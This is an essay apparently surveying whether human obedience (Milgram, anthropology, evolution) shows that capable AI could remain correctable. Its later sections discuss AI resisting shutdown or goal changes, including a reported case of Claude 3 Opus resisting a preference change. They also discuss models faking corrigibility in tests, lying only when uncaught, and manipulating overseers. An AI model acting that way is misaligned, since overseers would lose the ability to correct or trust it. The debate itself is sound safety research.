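Nothing so far explains why the hitchhiking norms should be useful to anybody, since people who can internalise norms can also internalise pointless or harmful ones. *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2014) argues that groups with helpful norms displaced groups without them. It opens with a passage in which Darwin lists obedience, along with courage and sympathy, among the qualities that would make a tribe victorious.

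They describe three ways a group's norms can spread. The group may grow faster than its neighbours or conquer them. Outsiders may imitate the group because it is doing well, as British and American firms copied the research laboratories that had put German dye makers ahead. People may also leave badly run groups to join it.

All three need groups to differ from one another. Richerson and colleagues give a condition for a norm that helps the group but harms the individual to spread:

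group benefit / individual cost > (1 − F) / F

F is the share of the trait's variation that lies between groups rather than within them. If F is 0.01, the benefit has to be 99 times the cost, but if F is 0.1, it has to be only nine times the cost. Migration and intermarriage keep genetic differences between neighbouring groups small. Cultural differences can stay larger because newcomers often adopt local customs and face punishment if they don't. Using an international survey of values, Richerson and colleagues report that neighbouring groups differ about ten times as much in culture as in genes.

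The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya who raid other peoples for cattle, are a strong example of costly cooperation. Half of all deaths among Turkana men come from raids between peoples. An average raid involves 315 men, most of them not close relatives, and no central commander makes them go. Warriors punish cowards from their own local group. The men approve of stealing animals from another people but disapprove of stealing from other Turkana, although their own territory would gain either way. Estimates from New Guinea suggest that competition between groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread a helpful custom to most groups in a region.

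Critics accept that groups compete but doubt that this competition is needed to explain the norms. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that modest punishment can sustain much cooperation without group selection. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, propose that rules reflect the relative power of self-interested parties to enforce them. On this view, a village obeys its chief because he and his relatives can punish anyone who doesn't. Others attribute the norms to evolutionary mismatch. In a small band, almost everyone knew what everyone else had done, and people may still behave towards strangers and distant officials as if their reputation were at stake.

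The disagreement depends largely on whether following the norms leaves the individual worse off. If Turkana men who stay at home suffer more than those who go raiding, selection on individuals is enough to explain why they go, but not why the punishment favours raiding over some other custom. Richerson and colleagues say that cultural group selection usually operates alongside the rival mechanisms and that nobody can yet measure their relative importance. Much of their evidence on how groups differ comes from survey answers, which require no sacrifice, so it is better evidence that groups hold different norms than that people make sacrifices for them.

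If powerful people impose deference, it should weaken when they lose their power or stop watching. If people have internalised it, it should last at least until they have raised children who think differently.

### When the experimenter left the room

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience in the early 1960s. He told each participant that the study was about punishment and learning. The participant was told to give another man, the learner, an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 each time to 450. The learner was an accomplice who received no shocks, but he protested and eventually fell silent. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter told him to go on. In the first version, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

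The 65% figure is the best known, but Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% gave the maximum shock. The share was 40% when the learner sat in the same room, 10% when two supposed fellow participants refused to continue, and zero when two experimenters gave contradictory orders.

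When the experimenter in Milgram's obedience studies gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end, and some told him they were raising the voltage while they kept giving the weakest shock. This looks like reluctance to defy someone face to face. People who felt a duty to obey would not have lied about the voltage, and a telephone shouldn't weaken trust in the scientist's judgement. Haslam and colleagues found that obedience also depended on how legitimate and how consistent the experimenter was, so respect for his position mattered too.

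Some participants probably suspected that the shocks were fake. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues reported from Milgram's archives that participants who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to stop. So 43.6% is probably too high an estimate of the share of people who would knowingly torture a stranger on request.

In a partial replication of Milgram's experiment published in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, to spare participants distress. In Milgram's comparable version, 79% of those who passed that point went on to the end. Burger found that 70% of his 40 participants were willing to continue past it, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's 40. He concluded that obedience had changed little in 45 years, but with such small samples the true fall could be anywhere from zero to about 30 percentage points.

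Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible. Alexander Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* that people harm others when they identify with an authority who presents the harm as virtuous. Milgram's participants thought they were helping science. The experimenter had four set phrases for urging them on, and only the last, which told them they had no choice, was plainly an order. Every participant in Burger's study who heard it refused. This is consistent with Haslam and Reicher's account, but the evidence is limited because only people who had already resisted three times heard the order.

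*Shock Treatment* makes the same argument about Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. The philosopher Hannah Arendt portrayed him as an ordinary bureaucrat who barely thought about what he was doing. More recent historical work portrays him and others like him as believers who knew what they were doing and looked for ways to do it better.

Experimental tests of this explanation have given mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told some people that they were helping neuroscience and others that they were helping social science. They expected people to identify more with neuroscience because it seems more like real science. In an online imitation of Milgram's procedure, the neuroscience group completed more trials in two studies but not in a third.

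Whatever the explanation, the participants were not simply submissive. Many argued, sweated and trembled before they obeyed, and whether similar people obeyed depended on who else was in the room. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reports that what a person does for the learner beforehand can also matter.

### Hunters, kings and parents

Laboratory experiments on obedience last about an hour, but anthropological evidence covers longer periods and suggests that submission to leaders is not a fixed part of human nature. Christopher Boehm surveyed studies of small-scale societies in 1993 and found that many of them actively kept would-be leaders down. People criticised and ridiculed these would-be leaders, ignored their orders, moved camp without them and, in extreme cases, killed them. Among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, a hunter who brings home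 a large animal can expect his neighbours to complain about how thin it is, so that he won't start to think of himself as a chief.

These people still obeyed rules. A hunter who shares his meat because the camp insists on it is deferring to the group. Boehm's later work, including *The moral consequences of social selection* (2014), is about how people's treatment of one another could have acted as a selective force. If bands shunned or killed those who broke their norms, people who could control themselves would have left more descendants. That might have produced the docility Simon describes without making people like having bosses.

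In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (2017), Sara Lowes, Nathan Nunn, James Robinson and Jonathan Weigel tested whether strong states teach obedience more thoroughly by studying descendants of the Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An outsider named Shyaam founded the kingdom in the 1620s by uniting a group of villages. It had taxes, police, juries and courts of appeal, and it expanded as far as the surrounding rivers. The Lele, who had the same ancestors, lived across one of those rivers and never had a state. The anthropologist Mary Douglas wrote that nobody in a Lele village could give orders and expect others to obey.

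The researchers studied 499 people in the city of Kananga, 80 of them Kuba. Each person sat alone in a tent with thirty 100-franc notes, together worth two or three days' wages, and a die with three black sides and three white. Before each roll, they chose in their heads which colour would stand for themselves and which for another party, such as a stranger or the provincial government. They then put a note in the envelope of whichever party the roll favoured. Nobody could tell whether a particular player cheated, but honest players would have given away 15 notes on average. People gave away about ten, and the Kuba gave about one note fewer than the others.

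In a second game, players had to divide real banknotes in private and could pocket some of them. Ten per cent of the Kuba stole, compared with 3.8% of the rest. That is only eight Kuba and 16 others, but the results of the two games are consistent. The gap was somewhat larger when the researchers compared only the Kuba and Lele who shared ancestors. The Bushong, who were at the centre of the kingdom and held many of its offices, did not learn its rules better either. They also gave away less than the Lele.

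Lowes and colleagues favour an explanation by the economist Guido Tabellini. Parents who care only about how their children behave have less reason to instil honesty if the police will prevent theft anyway. Kuba parents' survey answers fit this explanation. They were less likely than Lele parents to say that children should learn obedience, responsibility, respect for others and generosity, by about 16 percentage points on average. The two groups differed much less on imagination and independence. Other studies have found that good institutions and good behaviour go together, and evidence from one kingdom isn't enough to show which pattern is typical. Still, the Kuba seem to have obeyed their courts for generations without coming to value obedience for its own sake.

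People can also come to value obedience less where no state has risen or fallen. In 1924 the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd asked mothers in Muncie, Indiana, to choose the three most important things to teach children from a list of 15. The sociologist Duane Alwin later compared their answers with those from a 1978 repeat of the survey. The share choosing strict obedience fell from 45% to 17%, while the share choosing independence rose from 25% to 76%. The surveys cover only one town, and mothers who don't choose obedience may still expect it. Burger's results also suggest that people's obedience to an experimenter changed less than their ideals.

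Fifty-four years is about two generations, far too short for selection to have changed people's genes much. The content of the norms changed, but people's capacity to absorb them presumably stayed the same. A child who becomes independent because her parents admire independence is still docile in Simon's sense.

Almost everyone is open to being taught whom to obey, and that openness has probably been part of human nature for a very long time. Obedience to any particular authority is much weaker than this openness. It depends on whether the authority is present and seems legitimate, and on whether other people are still obeying. It can collapse within minutes when two others refuse, and a society can stop teaching it within a lifetime.

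## Does human deference show that a more capable agent could stay correctable?

People are far more capable than any other animal, and most of them still do a good deal of what others tell them. That suggests an argument that AI agents could also be capable and accept correction:

- Humans are capable, and they pursue goals, sometimes for decades.
- Many of them hold norms of deference that their parents, schools or churches instilled.
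- They keep these norms after thinking about them, and while competing with people who don't share them.
- Deference and capability can therefore go together, so it should be possible to train an AI that has both.

Even one person who fits this description would show that a capable agent can defer. Yudkowsky, the argument's best-known critic, thinks that even a superintelligence, a mind far more intelligent than any human, could in principle be corrigible, and that the core of corrigibility is probably simpler than the whole of human values. But he doubts that training would find that core, or that an AI's deference would last as the AI became more intelligent.

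### Believing that 51 is prime

In an online exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called deference "an unusually anti-natural shape for cognition". He compared it to believing that 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17). One could in principle build a superintelligence that held this belief, acted on it even at a loss, and was normal in every other way. But the belief would be hard to preserve. Whenever such a mind saw 51 eggs in three equal rows, it would have to avoid concluding that 51 is divisible by 3, and the better it became at reasoning, the more ways it would have of discovering the truth. If people trained it on examples of what they thought a believer would say, they would almost certainly fail to block them all.

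Yudkowsky thinks deference has the same weakness, because almost any detailed way of thinking leads away from it. His example is humans meeting aliens who eat babies. One could give people a strong feeling of respect for the aliens and train them hard from childhood to obey. They would still have their own ways of thinking about right and wrong, and if they became intelligent enough to follow those further, they would not conclude that they should defer to baby-eaters. Yudkowsky can just about imagine a person of average intelligence who went on deferring. He finds it much harder to imagine this of someone who understands exactly how the aliens work and can rewrite their own mind.

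He makes a similar prediction, somewhat reluctantly, about someone raised to defer to the Bible. Their faith might be strong at 20, but he thinks that if their intelligence kept rising, their way of forming beliefs would eventually break down. Nobody can test this, and plenty of very able people keep the faith they grew up with.

Yudkowsky's more damaging point is that we know from hindsight that religious faith can stick in human minds, whereas someone designing an AI's deference would have to know in advance what would stick in a mind much less like their own. Natural selection, the one process that did shape human minds from outside, did not make people defer to it. They feel no duty to leave as many descendants as they can, although that is all it selected for.

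### The murder pill and the button

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied corrigibility for over a decade. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they restate the case with a pill that makes people want to commit murder. Decent people would refuse it, even though they would enjoy murdering after taking it, because they object to the murders and not to the unpleasant feeling of committing them. An AI has the same reason to refuse a change to its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that training an AI to be corrigible would make it only look corrigible in training, and that a model trained on a great deal of human writing might merely act corrigible in tests.

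*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that an AI trained not to resist modification would very likely lose that habit as it became smarter. MIRI had looked for a deeper fix, an agent that would let people switch its goal with a button, for example from following instructions to shutting down. One proposal was to make both goals worth the same to the agent. If it expects to score 10 by finishing its task and 10 by shutting down, it has no reason to press the button or guard it. But if something goes wrong and it expects only 6 from the task, shutting down is worth 4 more, and the agent has a reason to frighten its users into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues had examined a repair that adjusts the score at the moment of the press, so that the agent never gains or loses by it. That agent won't try to cause or prevent the press, but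 it has no reason to keep the button working either. MIRI held workshops on the problem with several mathematicians, and nobody found a good solution.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post introducing these texts, links MIRI's confidence to technical intuitions its researchers formed in their work, and grants that readers are right to be wary of such confidence about something that has never happened. The failed attempts were also attempts to make an expected-utility maximiser corrigible, so they bear on other agents only if capable agents tend to become maximisers, which the human record puts in doubt.

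Yudkowsky and Soares also point to a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic, resisted a change to its preferences. They had expected smart AIs to do this. But later research found that differences in ability mostly don't explain why some models behave this way and others don't. At that level of ability, at least, more capable models did not automatically protect their goals.

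### Wanting to be corrected

According to Yudkowsky, Christiano has a different intuition, that a human who wanted to be corrigible to an alien could manage it without much difficulty. Natural selection gave people all sorts of desires, so training might give an AI the desire to be corrigible, and that AI could then help build more capable AIs that shared it.

Christiano replied that the AI could misjudge many things as long as it never did something irreversible, such as dismantling the means of correcting it, and that it could stay well clear of such actions. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that methods for keeping AI safe would continue to work as AI became more capable. He took Yudkowsky to be over 90% confident that they wouldn't.

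The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, also thinks there is room for error. He accepts that if an AI pursued a long-term outcome as hard as it could, even slightly wrong goals would be disastrous. But he would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse some kinds of action. Someone who refuses to lie on principle will not lie today, even if this means telling five lies next week. An AI with a similar attitude to instructions would obey an order to shut down, even though it could then follow no more. An AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist.

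An agent like this can rank its options consistently at any given moment, but the ranking changes over time. Today it cares about not lying today, and tomorrow it will care about not lying tomorrow. That may leave it open to losses that a maximiser would avoid. Carlsmith thinks the important question is how large these losses are, and that they may be small compared with other things that help an agent succeed. A person who wants to do better in life usually gains more from a public speaking class than from making their preferences immune to money pumps. The small losses that a money pump could have inflicted on grocery shoppers are consistent with this view.

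He takes another drawback more seriously. An AI that has to make money without breaking the law will earn less than one that breaks it without being caught. The harder it tries to make money, the more this restriction gets in the way, and it may find plans that the restriction doesn't quite cover.

If Carlsmith is right, the human case matters less than either side supposes, because an AI could be safe without having human motives. Image-recognition programs, for example, can sort photographs reliably even though they misread doctored pictures that would fool no human. But strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and Carlsmith still thinks relying on them in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

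### Approval Reward

If a human could be corrigible to an alien, something in human minds must make that possible. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Steven Byrnes (2025) proposes that it is a brain signal he calls Approval Reward. For example, a girl shares her lunch, sees that her friend is pleased, and feels good. Later, when she is alone and thinking of taking money from her mother's purse, she imagines what the friend would think of her and feels bad. The signal now responds to the thought of her friend's reaction, so she can't escape it by making sure that nobody is watching.

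Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following the rules, which is compatible with breaking them in private. The owner can reward only what they see, whereas Approval Reward acts on what a person is thinking and planning. It can therefore lead people to internalise a norm, so that they are proud of keeping it even when nobody would ever know.

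Byrnes's account would also explain why people are relaxed about their values changing. An expected-utility maximiser has a reason to keep its current goal, but Byrnes thinks that people's wishes about their own desires come mostly from what their friends and idols would admire. If those people admire an open mind, a person can be glad to have changed their values. It would also explain why people would refuse the murder pill, since hardly anyone has friends who would approve of taking it. So whether people accept a change to their values would depend on whose approval they care about.

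Byrnes quotes Christiano's remark that if normal people were helping some creatures and found that the creatures disliked it, they would try another way of helping. Byrnes agrees that normal people would, and thinks Approval Reward is the reason. An AI without it would have no such instinct.

Byrnes thinks that whether an AI has anything like Approval Reward depends on how developers build it. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they copy some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people. He takes no side on whether that behaviour would last in more powerful models. An agent trained only by reinforcement, with rewards for what it achieved, would lack Approval Reward unless its programmers put it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. He doubts that Approval Reward could fit into an ideal utility maximiser at all.

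In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that language models won't escape this problem by improving. He thinks that to go far beyond what humans already know, they would have to search for whatever actions bring about a desired result, and that such a search turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". One reader objected that developers already train language models with more and more reinforcement, and that a model that began by imitating people might keep human-like goals. The dispute matters most for models trained by both imitation and reinforcement, and Byrnes's account of the human brain doesn't settle it.

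Byrnes's account is partly conjecture. He places the signal in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but calls those groups hypothesised. Much of the behaviour he explains would also fit Gintis's picture, in which guilt and shame play the role of that signal.

### Can an AI learn it as a child does?

If people needed inherited machinery to internalise norms, bringing up an AI like a child would not be enough. When parents punish children for stealing, most children come to feel that stealing is wrong, while a few learn only not to get caught. The blogger Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky why an AI wouldn't learn the better lesson too. He suggested that because a clumsy five-year-old gets caught every time, "never steal" works as well as "don't steal if you'll get caught", so the child settles on the simpler rule and never revises it.

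In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a transcript of their conversation, Yudkowsky replied by comparing moral learning to fur growth. Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather, which takes more inborn machinery than always growing a thick one. Exposing a different species to the cold won't make it grow one. He thinks punishment similarly brings out morals that human children are already equipped to develop. He cited the Soviet Union's failure to raise a new kind of person, and experiments in which people solve a logic puzzle more easily when it involves catching cheats.

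The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that the evidence better supports the view that people's ability to follow norms comes from cultural evolution rather than inherited machinery specifically for norms. If she is right, an AI might learn more of this ability from people than Yudkowsky expects. It would still need some reason to care what people think, which a child has long before she understands any rules.

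### Deference among near-equals

People's deference also has limits that an AI's deference would have to lack for the AI to stay correctable. People often stop obeying an authority that abuses its position or that others defy, which helps protect them from tyrants. But an AI with faulty values might well judge its developers to be wrong or wicked, and that is when they would most need to correct it.

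People also don't usually defer on the matters that corrigibility is about. Carlsmith points out that humans resist being killed or brainwashed, even though they are not trying to wipe one another out. Soldiers do accept a high risk of death, so a person can put obedience above survival. But it is harder to find people who would let an authority replace values they hold dear with ones they find abhorrent.

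The best human examples are people who defer to someone less able. A surgeon who knows far more than the patient stops when the patient refuses the operation, and generals take orders from ministers who know much less about war. But other surgeons, courts and officers back the patient and the minister. Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people are motivated to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, which is why honest police can usually deal with corrupt police. So people can defer to the less able when those around them are about as able as they are and mostly share the norm. No human has ever been able to outwit all their supervisors together, so we can't infer from these examples that deference would be stable in an agent that could.

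A much more capable agent could also obey every order and still get its own way, as a courtier can by deciding what the king hears. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that the difference between advising people and manipulating them is hard to define because their goals are not fixed enough. Kings have had rival courtiers to warn them, but people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence was manipulating them.

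Humans also always have other desires that compete with their deference. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes to avoid this conflict by making deference an AI's only goal, so that no other goal would give it a reason to resist shutdown. Human behavior can't show whether this would work, because nobody wants only to defer. According to a summary by Robert Wiblin, Harms says that essentially no experiments have followed up on the proposal.

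Lastly, people can't rewrite their own minds. A reader of Byrnes's post on Approval Reward suggested that this makes the reward hard for humans to cheat, and that an advanced AI might modify itself to get the reward without earning it. Another reader described doing something similar using only their imagination. They replaced the people whose approval they pictured with a fictional character of their choosing, and began to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before. This is one anonymous report, but it is what one would expect if the reward depends on whom a person imagines watching. Byrnes has strong concerns that Approval Reward would not work in a highly capable AI, though he has no proof that it would fail.

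## Does gradient training punish incoherence more than natural selection did?

An AI is more likely to stay deferential if its training doesn't also push it hard towards pursuing a goal consistently. Developers shape AI models by gradient training, adjusting all of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, in small steps that lower a measured error or raise a reward. This is far faster than natural selection, but it can still leave incoherence in place if the incoherence doesn't affect the error or reward.

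### The smallest advantage selection can act on

Suppose a new gene makes people slightly more consistent, and each copy raises its bearers' number of children by a proportion s, the selection coefficient. The gene may still disappear by luck, for instance because its first bearer dies young. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the chance that a gene starting as a single copy eventually spreads to everyone:

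chance of taking over = 2s / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

N is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population in which luck would matter as much as it does in the real one. Geneticists often use about 10,000 for ancestral humans, which gives these chances:

| Advantage per copy (s) | Chance of taking over | Compared with a neutral gene |
|---|---|---|
| −0.00005 | 1 in 64,000 | 0.3 times |
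| 0 | 1 in 20,000 | the same |
| 0.00005 | 1 in 8,600 | 2.3 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 4,900 | 4 times |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500 | 40 times |

The usual rule is that luck decides the fate of any gene whose advantage is below about 1/(2N), which here is 0.00005, or one extra child in 20,000. *Molecular Population Genetics* puts the threshold twice as high, at 1/N. Neither threshold is sharp. A gene that leaves its bearers with one fewer child in 20,000 still has almost a third of a neutral gene's chance of taking over, so small faults can spread through a whole species.

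Nobody has measured how much inconsistent choices reduce the number of children people have. American households in the grocery study lost at most about 1% of their food spending to inconsistent choices. If losing 1% of one's food meant having 0.1% fewer children, selection could act on a gene that prevented the loss, but 499 out of 500 such genes would still disappear by chance.

### How long a useful gene takes to spread

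If luck played no part, a favoured gene would spread from one copy to nearly everyone in about (2/s) ln(2N) generations, where s is the gene's fitness advantage and N is the population size. If N is 10,000 and s is 0.001, that is about 20,000 generations, or 500,000 years at 25 years each. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, uses a nearly identical formula to calculate that a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through 100,000 people. The time depends mostly on s, as Roberts and Josephs (2026) point out in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*. A population ten times larger adds less than a quarter to the time, while an advantage ten times smaller makes it ten times longer.

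When the advantage is small, the formula overstates how long a gene takes to spread. Charlesworth's *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* (2019) explains that the formula is inaccurate while a gene is very rare or nearly universal, when luck matters most. The genes that survive being rare are mostly those that rose quickly by luck. Stephan's *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (2025) gives a formula that allows for this, which puts the time for the 0.1% advantage at about 7,400 generations, or 185,000 years.

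For s = 0.0001, the simple formula gives about 5 million years, which is much too long. *The effects of weak selection on neutral diversity at linked sites* (Charlesworth, 2022) shows that even a neutral gene takes only about 4N generations to spread through the population in the rare cases where it does so, and that a gene whose two copies each add the same advantage is always quicker. The time must therefore be under 40,000 generations, or a million years. The main obstacle for such a gene is that it hardly ever takes over.

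Humans have existed long enough for a gene with a 0.1% advantage to spread to everyone. Markets are much more recent. To spread through a population of 10,000 people in the 10,000 years since farming began, a new gene would have to raise its bearers' number of children by nearly 4% per copy, and by more in a larger population.

Coherence may also need several genes that are useful only together. For example, noticing a conflict among one's preferences is of little use to someone who can't resolve it. In Yudkowsky's example of such a dependency, gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to people who have gene A. When 1% of people have A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading through the population is one in a thousand. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common.

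But selection doesn't always have to wait for new genes. Thousands of existing genes affect a trait such as height, and a small change in how common each one is can shift the average quickly. *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response versus few large effect changes?* models a trait whose best value suddenly moves. The distance D between the population's average and the new best value then shrinks at a rate that depends on two quantities:

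change in D per generation = −(V_A / V_S) × D

V_A measures how much the trait varies for genetic reasons, and V_S is larger when selection against people away from the best value is weaker. If V_A is a fiftieth of V_S, the population moves half the distance to the best value in 35 generations, or under 900 years. *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* likewise describes a rapid first phase in which many gene variants become slightly more or less common, then a much longer one in which some spread to the whole population and others disappear.

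*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 16,000 ancient genomes. It found that selection had acted on hundreds of genes over the last 10,000 years, according to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*. The Brighter Side of News' *Natural selection is accelerating, massive DNA study finds* reports that selection accounted for only about 2% of the changes in how common genes were, while migration, mixing and luck accounted for most of the rest.

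The slowness of natural selection therefore doesn't explain human incoherence well on its own. If consistency were a single trait like height, and more consistent people raised noticeably more children, a few thousand years could have made a large difference. But the Chinese supermarket study suggests that consistency isn't one trait. Selection would then have had to work on each kind of lapse separately, and many lapses may have done too little harm for selection to act on.

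### One step of gradient training

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. It gives a probability to every word that might come next, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did. If it gave that word 20%, the error is 1.61, and if it gave it 25%, the error is 1.39. The training program then calculates a slope for every parameter, which is how much the error would rise if that parameter were slightly higher, and changes them all at once:

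new value = old value − step size × slope

Developers then train the model further by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. The program adjusts the parameters in the same way, to make the actions in successful attempts more likely.

Natural selection has much less information to work with than gradient training. A person's whole life yields one number, how many children they had, and that number doesn't show which genes helped. Ten thousand people in each of 10,000 generations make 100 million lives, while a large language model trains on trillions of words and gets an error for each one. A gene for noticing conflicts gave no advantage until there was also a gene for settling them, but a gradient step can improve both abilities together.

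People also can't pass on most of what they learn through their genes. The memorabilia dealers who had stopped overvaluing their own goods, for example, could not pass that on genetically. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this the genomic bottleneck. In a written debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that each person has to relearn what their parents already knew, and that this made people better at new tasks. One reader objected that most human DNA does nothing, so selection could have stored more knowledge there if that had been useful. Another replied that selection has to keep repairing useful DNA as mutations damage it, while useless DNA needs no upkeep. Ngo thinks the bottleneck has several causes, including the difficulty of getting knowledge from a parent's brain into the genome. Gradient training has no such bottleneck, because it changes the same parameters that hold what the model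 has learned, and developers can copy those parameters exactly.

Gradient training has a smaller advantage in feedback when developers score only the final result of a long task. A model may take thousands of actions and get a single score. Suppose a bad habit lowers its success rate from 50% to 49.95%, a loss of one part in a thousand. Developers would need about 16 million attempts with the habit and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss from the results alone. The same chance of detecting a gene that lowers the number of children by one part in a thousand would require about 8 million people with the gene and as many without it, if families average two children and vary only by luck. One attempt at a task reveals no more about a small fault than one human life does. But a computer can run thousands of attempts at the same time, while a human generation takes about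 25 years.

### A fault that training removes

Training should still push hardest towards coherence on long tasks. Suppose a coding agent converts a program's data from format X to Y, then from Y to Z, and then from Z back to X, each time because the new format looks better. It has used up its time without making progress. If developers reward it only for working programs, this habit lowers its reward whatever the program is for.

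The fruit trader from the first section shows what training would do to such a cycle. Suppose it is an AI that starts each game with an apple and a dollar. It gets the same three one-cent offers in turn (a quince, a pear, then an apple again), and the game ends when it refuses one. The developer doesn't care which fruit it ends up with and rewards it for the money it has left. Each of the AI's three parameters sets the probability that it accepts one of the offers. At first each probability is 90%, so the AI loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 cents a game on average.

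Suppose the training program then takes ten gradient steps of size 1 on the logarithms of those odds.

After them, the AI accepts the first offer 12% of the time and loses only 0.27 cents a game. But it would still accept the second offer 67% of the time and the third 84%. It now seldom gets that far, so those preferences rarely lose it money, and their slopes are close to zero. If someone handed it a pear, it would probably pay to swap the pear for an apple. Training has removed most of the loss but left much of the cycle in place. To remove the rest of the cycle, the developer would have to start some games with a pear or a quince.

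### Faults that training misses or teaches

Training doesn't correct an inconsistency that never lowers a score. Suppose a model recommends the safer of two bets to one user but puts a higher price on the riskier one when talking to another, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did. If human raters judge each answer separately and find both sensible, both get full marks. Nobody compares the two conversations, so training doesn't reconcile the answers. If the raters have the same bias as the students, they may even score the inconsistent answers higher than consistent ones.

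Pretraining can teach a model to be inconsistent, because it rewards accurate prediction of what people write. A model trained to predict the students' answers to the disease problem would do best by matching their choices, giving the certain outcome a probability of 72% under one wording and 22% under the other. Its log loss would average 0.56 per answer, compared with 0.69 for a model that ignored the wording and gave 47% both times. Gradient steps would therefore move the model towards the framing effect. A model can predict inconsistent people without being inconsistent itself, but one that answers questions by continuing the text in the likeliest way will tend to answer as people do.

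How much pressure a model gets to become coherent therefore depends on the mix of imitation and reward in its training. Imitating text pushes it towards human inconsistency, while rewards for results push it to drop the inconsistencies that get in the way. How coherent trained models turn out to be has to be measured separately.

Developers can also reward a model directly for deferring to them, whereas natural selection never rewarded deference to itself. If developers score only finished tasks, a model that stops when told to gets less reward, but if they reward stopping, the same training process makes the model more likely to stop. Carlsmith points out that models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in pretraining, before developers begin to shape their behaviour, so training can build motives on those concepts. Selection could not make people want to maximise their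 descendants in this way, because for most of their history people had no concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but thinks that understanding it early makes caring more likely.

### Is evolution a fair comparison?

Yudkowsky often uses evolution to argue that training will go wrong. Natural selection optimised people only for leaving descendants, but they invented contraception once they were capable enough. He expects gradient training to produce the same kind of gap between what developers reward and the goals a model ends up with.

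Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that comparing natural selection with gradient training matches up the wrong things. Selection acts on the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, much as a developer's training code sets up how a model learns. It has little effect on what an individual brain learns, which corresponds to the model's parameters. A modern person who uses contraception therefore has a new brain that learned from new surroundings, whereas the worry about AI is that a single trained model will behave differently in new surroundings. Pope compares selection's task to landing a plane at a particular airport when the only thing one can change is the shape of its body at take-off.

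Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the way a person's values form during their life is a better comparison. The brain has built-in rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food, and each experience changes the brain a little, so this process is closer to gradient training than natural selection is. Turner notes that it doesn't make people care only about their own rewards either. It has happened in billions of people, which gives researchers far more cases to study than human evolution, which happened once.

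One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly will fail at many tasks, while one that doesn't care about people can still be excellent at astronomy. A critic answered that training corrects whatever developers score, so they can punish bad conduct as reliably as bad astronomy. Some incoherence is like a reasoning error. An AI that converts data in a circle wastes effort whatever its goal is, so developers will punish this without meaning to. Other incoherence is more like a wrong preference. An AI that cares about honesty in one setting and speed in another may lose nothing by it, and no ordinary task will make it settle on a single goal.

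Pope also doubts that training could easily produce an agent with only one goal. Yudkowsky's example of a hard alignment problem is getting an AI to make an exact copy of a strawberry, down to its cells, without destroying the world. Pope replies that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying strawberries, and that training instils a tendency more easily when the data contain more examples of it. Human writing contains many examples of people balancing several aims and following instructions, and almost none of anyone pursuing a single aim at any cost. This argument is strongest for training by imitation. Training that rewards results could strengthen a tendency that is rare in human writing, as long as the model sometimes acts on it.

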